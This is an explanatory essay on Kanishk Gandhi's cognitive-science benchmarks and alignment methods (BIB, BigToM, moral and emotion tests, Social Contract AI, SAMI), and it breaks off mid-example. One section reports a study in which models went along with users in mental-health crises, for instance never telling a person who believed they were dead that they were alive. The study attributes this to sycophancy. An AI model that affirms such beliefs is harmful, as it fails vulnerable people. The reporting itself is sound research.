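# Kanishk Gandhi's cognitive-science approach to evaluating and aligning AI

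## Tests designed for infants, given to machines (2021–2023)

Kanishk Gandhi is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how well AI systems understand people and how to train them to do it better. His methods come largely from psychology. Developmental psychologists have spent decades running experiments on what babies know about other people before they can speak, and cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of how adults infer each other's intentions. Gandhi and his co-authors turn those experiments and models into tests for machines and, in later work, into training methods. This research bears fairly directly on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because an assistant that cannot work out what someone wants is unlikely to respect it. Nearly all of the research is joint work, and Jan-Philipp Fränken is the first author of several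 of the papers closest to alignment.

Gandhi writes on his homepage that he is interested in "building machines that understand people". He took a degree in electrical engineering at IIT Kanpur in India in 2018 and a master's at New York University in 2020, then stayed on as a researcher with Brenden Lake and Moira Dillon, whose lab studied human and machine learning side by side. On a web page from those years, he asked how infants of perhaps 15 months can understand that other people's desires and beliefs differ from their own, when artificial agents with vastly more training cannot. He went on to a doctorate at Stanford under Noah Goodman. According to his Stanford profile, he was a postdoctoral scholar in computer science there in 2026, mentored by Michael Bernstein.

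### Inferring a goal from a choice

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict their actions from them. Babies cannot say what they think others believe or want, so researchers measure where they look. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant watches the same kind of event several times and then sees a new ending. If infants look longer at one ending than at another, researchers interpret this as surprise.

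Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment with infants of five and nine months shows why such a test needs a control condition. The infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left, with a bear on the right. If the hand had then reached for the bear, a longer look would have proved little, because the infants might have noticed only that the hand moved to a new place. So Woodward swapped the toys. The familiar reach to the left now got the bear, and a reach to the right got the ball. Infants who had tracked only the movement should look longer at the reach to the right, while infants who thought the hand was after the ball should look longer at the reach to the left. The infants looked longer at the reach to the left.

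Cognitive scientists have a mathematical version of this inference. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, call probabilistic models the dominant approach to formalising theory of mind. A Bayesian model of theory of mind asks which goal would make the observed actions most probable:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

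The last term, the prior, is how likely the observer thought each goal before seeing anything. Take an agent that picks its preferred object 90% of the time, and an observer who starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent prefers A or B. The agent picks A three times. If it prefers A, the chance of that is 0.9³ = 0.729. If it prefers B, the chance is 0.1³ = 0.001. The even prior cancels, so the probability that the agent prefers A is 0.729/0.730, or about 0.999. A fourth choice of A then has a probability of about 0.90 and a choice of B about 0.10, so B is the surprising event. (More evidence would hardly raise the surprise any further, since by assumption the agent strays one time in ten.)

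In some cases, the observer should not be surprised when an agent chooses B. If the agent is new, the observer knows nothing about its preferences and should consider A and B equally likely. If a wall encloses A, the agent can only choose B. These cases make good test items because a machine that had merely learned "A comes next" would get both wrong. Gandhi's later work on assistants uses a similar idea, inferring norms from behaviour.

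### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned experiments like Woodward's into computer-generated animations, with 1,000 pairs of endings for each of five tasks. The viewer looks down on a small grid where plain coloured shapes represent the agent, objects and tools. Eight familiarisation videos set up an expectation, and a test video then fits or breaks it. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the familiarisation videos than the expected one does, so a viewer who goes by appearance will expect the wrong ending.

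The preference task adapts Woodward's experiment to a grid. An agent repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects, always in roughly the same place, and then the objects swap places. The task tests whether the observer thinks the agent wants the object or the location. In the multi-agent task, the objects appear in varying places across the grid and the agent keeps choosing the same one. At test, either this agent or a new one goes to the other object, and the observer should be surprised only if the familiar agent does so. In the inaccessible-goal task, the agent goes to the object it had previously passed over, in one ending because barriers enclose its preferred object and in the other for no reason.

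The efficiency task involves no choice between objects. An agent takes a curved path around a barrier to reach its goal, and then the barrier disappears or moves. If the agent still takes the old path, which is now needlessly long, the observer should be surprised. In one version, the two endings last equally long, so the observer cannot tell them apart by duration. Another version adds an "irrational" agent that took the same curved paths when no barrier was in the way. When both agents take inefficient paths at test, only the first agent's behavior should surprise the observer. The instrumental task adds a key, a lock and a removable green barrier around the object. The observer should expect the agent to fetch the key when the barrier blocks the object, and to ignore the key when the barrier is absent or does not block the object.

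Gandhi and colleagues supplied 28,000 training episodes in place of a baby's few minutes of familiarisation. The episodes show only expected endings, and they present the skills in pieces that a network must combine to pass the test. In the preference training, both objects sit right beside the agent, so the episodes never show an agent travelling to a preferred object. In the instrumental training, the barrier encloses the agent, whereas at test it encloses the object.

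The team tried three main networks, all using ideas from ToMnet, an earlier neural network for predicting agents' behaviour. BC-MLP and BC-RNN learned to predict the agent's next move. BC-MLP summarised the familiarisation videos by averaging over separate moments, while BC-RNN read the frames in order. The third, Video-RNN, predicted the next frame of the video. A fourth network, trained by reinforcement learning on recorded behaviour, did about as well as BC-MLP and BC-RNN. A network's surprise was its largest prediction error in the test video, and its score was the percentage of pairs in which the unexpected ending produced the larger error, so guessing would score 50%.

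| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficiency: old path now wasteful | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficiency: endings of equal length | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental: harmless barrier | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
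| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

BC-MLP's 26.3 on the preference task is probably the most informative score. The network was wrong about three times in four, more often than if it had guessed, because it had learned that the agent prefers a location, the mistake Woodward's swap was designed to expose. The other two networks mostly predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. The instrumental scores show a different shortcut. A network that always predicts that the agent will go straight to the object does very well when there is no barrier and badly when a barrier blocks the way.

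Some of the failure may have little to do with understanding agents. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the recurrent networks, trained on short clips, could not handle the longer ones in the evaluation. What Video-RNN had learned about efficiency also depended on how the scene looked. Its score for noticing when an agent took an old, now inefficient path fell from 99.2 to 66.3 when they rendered the same scenes in 3D.

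### What infants did with the same videos

In 2021, BIB's expected answers were still based on earlier infant studies, most of which had used richer displays such as live actors. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed BIB videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. They first gave 26 infants the preference and efficiency tasks. A second, preregistered experiment included 58 infants and 288 sessions, and 32 infants completed all six tasks, which now included a separate task for the irrational agent.

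In two of the six tasks, infants looked longer at the unexpected ending, in which the agent switched objects (p = .049) or an efficient agent took a wasteful path (p = .008). The object-switching result was barely significant, but the first experiment had found it too. The team found no reliable difference in the tasks with the newcomer, the walled-in goal, the inefficient agent or the unnecessary key. In the newcomer task, infants if anything looked longer at the ending that the benchmark counts as expected.

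Stojnić and colleagues offer reasonable explanations. The new agent first appeared in the ending that infants were supposed to expect, so they may have looked at it because it was new. Barriers moved between familiarisation and test, so infants may have thought they were seeing a different place. The key was a tool they had never handled. Even if these explanations are right, BIB's expected answers lack direct support from infants on most of its tasks.

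According to the NYU press release that Medical Xpress (2023) carried, the networks lack foundational principles of commonsense psychology that infants possess. The data support this for goals, since infants expected the agent to pursue an object and no network did. The results on efficiency are more mixed. The networks reacted to an efficient agent's wasteful path even more strongly than the infants did. Stojnić and colleagues say the difference lies in responses to agents that had been inefficient from the start, which infants, unlike the networks, still expected to become efficient in a new setting. That claim is weak because the infants' result on this task was not significant by itself (p = .119), and the argument relies on finding no difference between that result and the one on the efficient-agent task.

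The team also computed an overall distance between each network's pattern of surprise and the infants'. The video model was the closest network, at 0.297, but a hypothetical observer with no expectations was closer still, at 0.143. This result highlights the networks' failure, but the comparison was unplanned, and such an observer is bound to do well when the infants showed no clear expectation in four of the six tasks.

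### A solution with the psychology built in

By then a different kind of model had all but solved the benchmark. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wrote the relevant psychology into the program. Their model, HBToM, assumes that each agent has a preference among objects and a degree of efficiency, and it learns both from the eight familiarisation videos, much as in the example with A and B. If barriers enclose an object, the model strikes it from the list of possible goals and rescales the rest. For each remaining goal a planner computes what every move would cost, and the model supposes that the agent chooses move *a* in state *s* with probability

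π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q is the negative of the total cost of reaching the goal through that move, the sum runs over all available moves, and β is the agent's efficiency. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the lowest-cost route. Suppose cost is measured in steps and the agent must choose between a 4-step route and a 6-step route. It takes the shorter one about 88% of the time at β = 1 and half the time at β = 0. An agent that keeps wandering therefore lowers the estimate of β, which makes its next detour less surprising.

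HBToM measures surprise in three ways: how much its estimate of the goal changes during the test video, how much its estimate of efficiency changes, and how improbable the movements are overall. Small classifiers convert these measures into a plausibility rating. The model scored 99.7 on preference, 99.2 on multi-agent, 99.7 on inaccessible goals, 96.0 on efficiency and 98.5 on instrumental actions.

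Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave HBToM the positions of agents and objects directly, whereas the original networks had to find them in the video. They also programmed in how keys and locks work and tuned the classifiers on synthetic data. In *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) declined to compare their own network with HBToM because its assumptions were strong and its measure of surprise came from data resembling the evaluation set.

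Gandhi and colleagues had explicitly allowed built-in knowledge, however, because infants may also arrive at the lab with knowledge of agents. IRENE, the network that Bortoletto and colleagues built, is a useful comparison because it also reads a symbolic description of each scene (the type, position, colour and shape of every element) but has to learn the psychology from the training episodes. It improved on earlier networks in the multi-agent task (74.9) and with irrational agents (85.7), but scored 48.5 on preference, no better than chance. Symbolic input is evidently not enough on its own, so most of HBToM's advantage probably comes from the assumption that agents have goals and plan how to reach them.

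HBToM is good evidence that a few assumptions about preference, efficiency and planning are sufficient for these tasks. How a machine could learn these assumptions, which is the harder half of the challenge, remains an open question, as does whether they would carry over to messier environments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the engineering gets harder as environments become more realistic and goals more complex. Chandra and colleagues argue more generally that every probabilistic model so far captures reasoning about one particular agent in one particular task, and that none models theory of mind itself. HBToM also scores nearly perfectly on tasks where 11-month-olds showed no measurable expectation, so it matches the benchmark's correct answers better than it matches the infants' behavior.

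The same gap between the answers scored as correct and infants' responses complicates the later scores. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, trained a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of earlier frames to attend to. It scored about 81 on the preference task, far above the original networks, but stayed at chance on the multi-agent task. With irrational agents it scored 34, well below chance, because it treated efficient and inefficient agents almost alike. Hein and Diepold point out that this behavior is closer to what Stojnić and colleagues reported for infants than the "correct" answer is. They also found shortcuts behind the good scores. On the instrumental task, the transformer usually predicted that the key would vanish at the first step, before the agent had collected it, most likely because the key always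 lay next to the agent in training.

None of the five tasks tests reasoning about beliefs. The agents in BIB can see the whole grid, so they are never wrong about what it contains. Gandhi and colleagues claimed to test only one component of theory of mind, reasoning about goals and intentions. They named the false-belief test, in which someone looks for an object where they last saw it even though it has since been moved, as the natural extension. Gandhi's next benchmark, BigToM, used written stories to give that test to large language models.

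## Generated tests of belief, moral judgement and emotion (2023–2026)

By 2023, researchers were most interested in large language models, which read stories instead of watching animations. They had begun giving these models the false-belief tests that psychologists use with children, and the results conflicted. In one test, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label, and the model has to say what she thinks the bag contains. Several models answered correctly. But when Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, changed such stories slightly, for example by making the bag transparent, models still answered "chocolate".

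Flaws in the tests made it hard to draw conclusions. Psychologists had written only small sets of items, and models might have been trained on them. Crowdworkers had written tens of thousands, but many of their questions had no clear answer. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model write a test, called BigToM, following a plan that the researchers controlled.

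### From a causal template to 5,000 stories

The researchers first draw a causal template, an abstract graph of causes and effects. In BigToM's template, a person wants something, perceives something and forms a belief. Then an event changes the world, and whether the person notices it determines what they believe and do next.

In the second stage, GPT-4 fills in the template with one sentence per variable. In one example, Noor, a barista, wants to make a drink with oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk and believes the pitcher contains it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. GPT-4 also writes a sentence in which Noor sees the swap, another in which she does not, and the action she would take in each case.

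Finally, the researchers combine the sentences into matched stories. If Noor sees the swap, the story belongs to the true-belief condition, and if she misses it, to the false-belief condition. They then ask for one of three inferences:

- **Forward belief:** given what Noor saw, what does she believe is in the pitcher?
- **Forward action:** given what Noor saw, what will she do? The model has to work out her belief on the way.
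- **Backward belief:** given what Noor did, what does she believe? The story leaves out whether she noticed the swap.

Backward belief is the hardest because two things are unknown. In the terms of the Bayesian model that reads goals from choices,

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × Σ P(belief | percept) × P(percept)

where the sum runs over noticing and not noticing. An observer has to weigh how likely Noor was to see the swap as well as how well each belief explains her action.

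Each inference comes in a true-belief and a false-belief version, with or without a sentence stating Noor's initial belief, and with either the swap or an irrelevant event such as a musician starting to play. Together these make 24 conditions. A 25th tests only what Noor believes after she fills the pitcher. BigToM applies all 25 conditions to 200 filled-in templates, for a total of 5,000 items.

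### Why the answers count in pairs

Gandhi and colleagues credit a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the true-belief version right. Without this rule, a model that always repeated the initial belief, answering that Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk, would get every false-belief item right without understanding anything about Noor. Under the rule it scores zero, because it gets every true-belief item wrong.

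Some real models came close to doing this. On forward belief with the initial belief stated, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 got 98% of the false-belief items right but only 27% of the true-belief items, and both versions right 25% of the time. Someone tossing a coin would do as well. GPT-4 did far better on the forward inferences, with no example to learn from:

| GPT-4, both versions right | Initial belief not stated | Initial belief stated |
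|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | .97 | .90 |
| Forward action | .79 | .90 |
| Backward belief | .40 | .40 |

People also found backward belief difficult. Twenty participants, who read the versions with the initial belief stated, got 82% right in the true-belief condition and 72% in the false-belief condition. Gandhi and colleagues attributed this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the person in the story had learned of the change. If these figures count each version separately, people got both right between 54% and 72% of the time, depending on how their errors overlapped. GPT-4 scored 40%, below that range, and 49% when given one solved example, which the human participants had also seen.

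On the same items, GPT-4 scored 62% for true beliefs and 77% for false beliefs. It would seem to have beaten people if judged on the false-belief items alone. When the story did not state the initial belief, the scores were 86% and 53%, so stating it mostly pushed GPT-4's answers towards that belief. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's inferences mirror human patterns but are less reliable. That seems right for the forward inferences, but I would put it more weakly for backward belief, because the human baseline is 20 people and GPT-4's errors depended so much on whether the story stated the initial belief.

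The evaluation may be circular, because GPT-4 wrote the stories and then scored best on them. Gandhi and colleagues reply that filling in a template is a different task from inferring a missing variable. Their reply is more convincing for backward belief than for forward action, where the "correct" action is one that GPT-4 wrote for someone who had, or had not, noticed the event.

They also checked whether a model gains from having written the test, by having Anthropic's Claude 2 write 30 templates' worth of stories, or 750 items. GPT-4 scored 85.8% on Claude 2's items and 86.1% on its own, while Claude 2 scored 67.5% on its own items and 70.8% on GPT-4's. Neither model did noticeably better on its own items, which is fairly good evidence against the worry. The check cannot expose flaws in the template, because both sets of stories share it.

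### Moral dilemmas

Researchers can use the same method wherever they can draw the causes as a graph. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to moral dilemmas. It varies three factors that psychologists and philosophers have long studied: whether the harm is a means to something good or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or bound to happen anyway, and whether the person causes it by acting or fails to prevent it. The combinations give eight versions of each of 50 stories, or 400 items.

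In one story, Noor is an architect who can renovate a park, but residents would lose the use of it for a while. In the "inevitable" version, they would have lost it anyway because of a city mandate for construction. In the "omission" version, a colleague renovates the park and Noor does not stop her. GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both at once, so the team had it write them separately and supervised that stage.

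One hundred people then rated items from ten of the stories, all with mild harms because severe harm can hide the effects of other factors. They judged whether the action was permissible and whether the person intended the harm. They rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. The effects on permissibility were small, with ratings 0.09 lower for a means than for a side effect and 0.24 lower for avoidable harm than for unavoidable harm.

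Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect of acting rather than failing to act, but their estimate for permissibility is 0.08, with a 95% interval (0.02 to 0.15) that excludes zero. If anything, people were slightly more lenient towards someone who acted, the opposite of what the team had predicted. One possible reason is that failing to act in these stories meant not stopping another person, whereas in a trolley problem it means letting a runaway trolley continue. The team also suspects that readers of the "avoidable" stories assumed somebody else would renovate the park if Noor did not.

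GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern as people for means and avoidable harm, and no clear difference between acting and failing to act. Their ratings correlated with people's, though less closely for intention, where the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. So the models' judgements depend on some of the same features as people's, at least in ten stories with mild harms. The ratings cannot show whether people's judgements are the right ones to copy, which is a moral question.

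### Emotions, and a wrong answer key

In tests of emotion, even the expected answer is uncertain. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) starts from a psychological theory that people's emotions depend on how they appraise an event, for example whether they think it fits their goals or was under their control. Suppose Amy wants to attend the local state college and it rejects her. The theory predicts frustration if she thought she could influence the decision, and disappointment if she thought admissions were mostly random.

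In the template, an outcome and two appraisals cause an emotion. The appraisals are goal fit and control in ten stories, and safety and expectedness in another ten. The researchers hid one of the four variables and asked the reader to infer it from the others, which yielded 32 items per story. They then made a second copy of every item with a computer-generated facial expression, for a total of 1,280 items.

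They also put the questions to 567 people, collecting about 20 answers per question. For emotions in the safety and expectedness stories, the theory-based answers assigned in advance matched the majority answer only 41% of the time, while participants agreed with the majority of the other participants 69% of the time. Gandhi and colleagues therefore dropped the theoretical labels and scored models against the majority answer. BIB's expected answers had a similar weakness, but researchers did not compare them with infants' responses until two years after the benchmark.

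The revised version of the study tests GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are some of the scores for text-only stories, as percentages of agreement with the majority. Guessing would give 25% for emotions and 50% for everything else.

| Inference | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (goals and control) | 64.0 | Claude 62.3 |
| Outcome (goals and control) | 91.7 | GPT-4 80.9 |
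| Outcome (safety and expectedness) | 76.1 | Claude 89.2 |
| Fit with goals | 86.1 | GPT-4 88.6 |
| Control | 72.8 | Claude 86.8 |
| Safety | 70.3 | Claude 60.9 |

In three of these rows, the model agrees with the majority more often than people do, but the comparison favours the model. If 70% of people choose the majority answer to every question, the average person scores about 70%, while a model that always gives the majority answer scores 100%. The model has learned what most people would say. The other 30% may have understood Amy perfectly well and read her story differently, and they were not asked to guess the most popular answer. Gandhi and colleagues speculate that models might one day understand emotions better than the average person, but these results don't show that one already does.

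A related concept in research on predicting human behaviour is the noise ceiling, which Oh and Gobet (2026) define in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* as the best achievable prediction given the irreducible randomness in people's responses. If Gandhi and colleagues had scored models against each person's answer instead of the majority answer, no fixed answer in the 70% example could have scored above 70%.

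One of their tests penalises a model that only ever gives the majority answer. They drew 20 answers from each model and compared their spread with the spread of human answers. The models came closer to the human spread than a uniform guess on every task, though they did less well on safety and expectedness. I find this better evidence than the scores above 100% of human agreement, which reward the popular choice. But Amy is fictional and has no feelings to check, so to show that a model understands emotions better than people do, researchers would need to compare its inferences with what real people report feeling.

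### What matching people's answers can show

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement over whether language models have theory of mind comes from confusing whether a model gives the same answers as people with whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. A lookup table, for example, can give the right product for every pair of numbers in it without having learned to multiply. Hu and colleagues think tests should test for the computation, and they name BigToM as a good example because it varies the observations, goals and beliefs in a causal graph.

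BigToM's score is a count of correct answers. Its matched stories rule out particular shortcuts, such as repeating the initial belief, but there may be others. The BigToM paper gives an example. After GPT-4 was shown one solved item with the reasoning written out, it got both versions of nearly every forward-action item right. Gandhi and colleagues caution that imitating the reasoning in the example is enough to solve most of the items.

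More direct evidence of how models reach their answers has to come from inside them. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for units in language models that respond more to stories about mental states than to matched control stories. They found suggestive evidence that models use some of the same machinery for theory of mind and for working out what a speaker implies. That would make it less likely that models rely on a lookup table of false-belief stories, although the shared machinery could still differ from a person's.

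Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. A model that gets the transparent-bag story wrong may have missed that Sam can see what is inside the bag. When Gandhi and colleagues added a sentence saying that the person could see through the container, most of GPT-4's errors on such stories disappeared. Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as models, so researchers should measure human performance rather than assume it is perfect.

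Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into deciding whether a situation calls for it and then making the right inference. Most benchmarks test only the inference. A question such as "Does Noor believe the milk pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk?" already shows that her belief matters. An assistant usually gets no such hint. If a user asks for help with a plan that rests on a mistake, the assistant has to notice the mistake unprompted, and BigToM doesn't measure how often it would.

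### How newer models do

The original studies all tested old models, so the failures they found are weak evidence of what models could do at the end of 2026. The BigToM study used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the moral-dilemma study used another GPT-4 version from that year, and the newest model in the emotion study dates from 2024.

More recent scores come mainly from other tests. In *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 86 and 90 on false-belief stories, depending on the measure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 87 and 96. GPT-5 scored as low as 73 on some other kinds of story. *CogToM* (2026) covers 46 types of task in more than 8,000 items and found clear differences among 22 models, including GPT-5.1. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that models trained to reason before answering are less vulnerable to changes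 in the prompt or the story, the weakness Ullman had exposed.

We would probably not learn much about these models from BigToM anyway. GPT-4 had almost no room to improve on the forward inferences, and a backward-belief score far above the human one might only mean that a model had learned how the answer key resolves ambiguous stories. Hu and colleagues also warn that companies can train closed models on published test items, and BigToM has been public since 2023.

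### Recognising distress and responding to it

A model may infer what someone feels and still respond badly. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten messages that a person in a mental health crisis might send, two for each of five symptoms. In one, the person mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question that should make a careful listener suspect suicidal thoughts. In another, the person says they know they are dead. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas, co-authored both this study and the one on emotions.

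Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time overall, even with instructions based on clinical guidelines, and GPT-4o's rate for delusions was only about 45%. None of the models told the person who claimed to be dead that they were alive. Moore and colleagues think the likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user says.

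Ten messages are a small sample, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The researchers also used GPT-4o to grade the replies, with narrow questions such as whether a reply told the person that they were probably alive, and found it reliable when they checked its grades against human ratings. GPT-4o could thus identify bad replies when asked the right question, yet it wrote such replies itself, which suggests that the trouble was not simply a lack of knowledge. The emotion study's multiple-choice questions resemble the grading task much more than the conversation.

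## Teaching assistants group norms and written principles (2023–2026)

Companies that build assistants have to decide how the assistants should behave and train them accordingly. In one approach, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a constitution, a set of behavioural principles in plain language. A model criticises and revises its own answers to fit these principles, and the developers train it on the results. Anthropic's current constitution for its model Claude contains some fixed prohibitions, such as never helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. The rest, according to *Living constitutions* (2026), consists of broad values, with an argument for each.

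Gandhi co-authored two further proposals, both with Jan-Philipp Fränken as first author. Social Contract AI has the assistant work out a group's norms by watching the group, without a written constitution. SAMI trains a model to follow a written constitution without human ratings or example answers.

### Social Contract AI

*Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) objects that a constitution may reflect its writers' preferences and may not fit tasks they did not foresee. People mostly get along through informal, unwritten agreements. The proposed assistant therefore has only one fixed instruction, the meta-principle, which is to find out the group's norms and act on them.

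The paper describes this as "inversion of agreement", an idea it takes from the psychologist Sydney Levine and her co-authors. If you know what people want and what situation they are in, you can predict what they will agree to. You can also reason in reverse, inferring what they want from what they agree to. If housemates take turns cooking without discussing it, a newcomer can infer that they care about sharing the work and offer to take a turn. Inferring a group's norm this way has the same form as inferring an agent's goal from its choices.

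Fränken and colleagues tried this in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the second accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. GPT-4 played every part. Each simulated user had a hidden policy, such as "be selfish when making offers", and kept it throughout, while the assistant started with a random policy. A round consisted of eight exchanges between users and two between a user and the assistant, which proposed in one and responded in the other.

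After each round, a separate copy of GPT-4 read the record and the meta-principle and wrote a new policy for the assistant. Fresh copies then played the next round with this policy, without seeing the record or the meta-principle. The model itself never changed, so everything the assistant learned had to fit into the written policy. Fränken and colleagues compare each rewrite to sampling from the policies that the record makes probable, though the system never calculates probabilities.

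They ran 20 simulations of five rounds in each setting and measured the share of the money the proposer offered. When all users had the same policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision. This norm was easy to spot, since selfish users offered nothing and altruistic users offered everything. When 80% of the users were selfish and 20% altruistic, about 80% of the runs ended with a selfish assistant and about 20% with an altruistic one.

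Misleading language slowed the assistant's learning. Some altruistic users were rude ("You better be grateful for this generous offer, you ungrateful swine!"), and after five rounds the assistant's offers were still less generous than theirs. Flattery from selfish users had a similar effect. The model evidently inferred the norm partly from tone.

Changing the currency also changed the assistant's behaviour. After learning to be selfish with dollars, it did not reliably stay selfish when dividing grams of medicine. The altruistic prior that Fränken and colleagues had arbitrarily given it strongly influenced its offers of medicine. In a similar case, the assistant gave away 22 of 33 litres of baby formula and, when asked why, said that formula matters for infants' well-being. The paper treats this as a failure to generalise, but it is hard to say what success would have been, because the assistant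 had never seen how the group divides medicine, and plenty of people who drive a hard bargain over money would share a scarce drug.

### From simulated groups to real ones

The result for mixed groups is limited because each run produced only one policy. The 80/20 split appears only across runs, and a real group would get one assistant. If that assistant is selfish with probability 0.8 and deals with a random member of the group, their norms match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whereas an assistant that copied the majority would match 80% of the time. Neither assistant would do much for the minority. Fränken and colleagues suggest having the assistant learn several policies within a run, which would at least let it represent the disagreement.

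A bigger weakness is that the users were all copies of GPT-4. The researchers removed randomness from their choices so that noise would not interfere with learning. Real people are less predictable, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. In that study, 451 people played the customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that normally uses language models for this role. The simulated customers were generally politer, volunteered more information and complained less. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with about 15% for people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

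Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, made a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an assistant that learned norms from simulations might misread some groups more than others.

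Better simulators may help somewhat. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that existing simulators mostly imitate how people write and miss the beliefs and emotions behind it. They trained a simulator to infer these mental states as well as write the reply. It scored 16.3% higher than the best alternative at matching real people's replies, but its average score was still only about 13 out of 100. None of these studies used the ultimatum game, but the assistant in that game learned more slowly when tone and behaviour diverged, and real users would probably present it with more such cases.

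Even with real users, an assistant that offers nothing because everyone else offers nothing has learned what people do, which may not be what they endorse. Members of a selfish group may dislike the norm and follow it only because the others do. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that assistants should aim for the agreement that the people affected would reach under fair conditions. Noah Goodman, who supervised Gandhi's doctorate, co-wrote both this paper and *Social Contract AI*.

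One formal version of their standard selects the arrangement with the largest product of everyone's gains over having no agreement. Suppose two players have $10 to split and each values every dollar equally. An offer of nothing gives 10 × 0 = 0, a 9:1 split gives 9, and an even split gives 25, the maximum. The standard therefore favors an even split for the group from which Social Contract AI would learn to offer nothing.

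Working out the ideal agreement for every decision would take too much computation. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that an assistant follow ordinary rules in ordinary cases, treating them as stored results of earlier agreements, and simulate a negotiation when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. They tested this on four models by changing the prompt. Following rules worked in easy cases but often failed when breaking a rule would have benefited everyone. Simulated bargaining gave nearly perfect answers but made the models write the most text. Letting a model choose between the two methods was a compromise between accuracy and the amount of text.

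The researchers wrote the cases themselves and used the bargaining standard to set the correct answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can apply the standard, but it doesn't show whether real people would endorse the results. A simulated negotiation also shares the weakness of simulated users, because the model has to guess what absent people want.

### SAMI: making the constitution count

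SAMI instead starts with principles that somebody has already written. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information: Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that a base model, one trained only to predict text, already weakly connects principles with the behaviour they describe. SAMI tries to strengthen this connection by increasing the conditional mutual information between constitutions (sets of principles) and responses, which measures how much the constitution tells you about the response to a given query. This quantity is zero if the model writes the same response whatever the constitution.

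The training works as follows:

1. A language model writes some principles and their opposites, such as keeping summaries brief and making them lengthy. Combinations of these form the constitutions.
2. For each query, the program picks two constitutions, and the model in training writes a response under each.
3. The model calculates how probable each response is under each constitution.
4. Training makes each response more probable under its own constitution, compared both with the same response under the other constitution and with the other response under the same one.
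5. The updated model writes the responses for the next iteration, but training starts again from the original model.

Calculating mutual information exactly is not feasible, so SAMI maximises a lower bound. For a query *x* and *C* constitutions, where the model π wrote response y_j under constitution c_j, the objective is

(1/2C) Σ_j [ log( π(y_j | x, c_j) / R_j ) + log( π(y_j | x, c_j) / K_j ) ]

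averaged over queries. R_j is the average probability of all the responses under constitution c_j, so the first term is a contrast over responses. K_j is the average probability of response y_j under all the constitutions, so the second is a contrast over constitutions.

Suppose the log-probabilities for one query are these:

| | Constitution 1 | Constitution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | −20 | −22 |
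| Response 2 | −24 | −21 |

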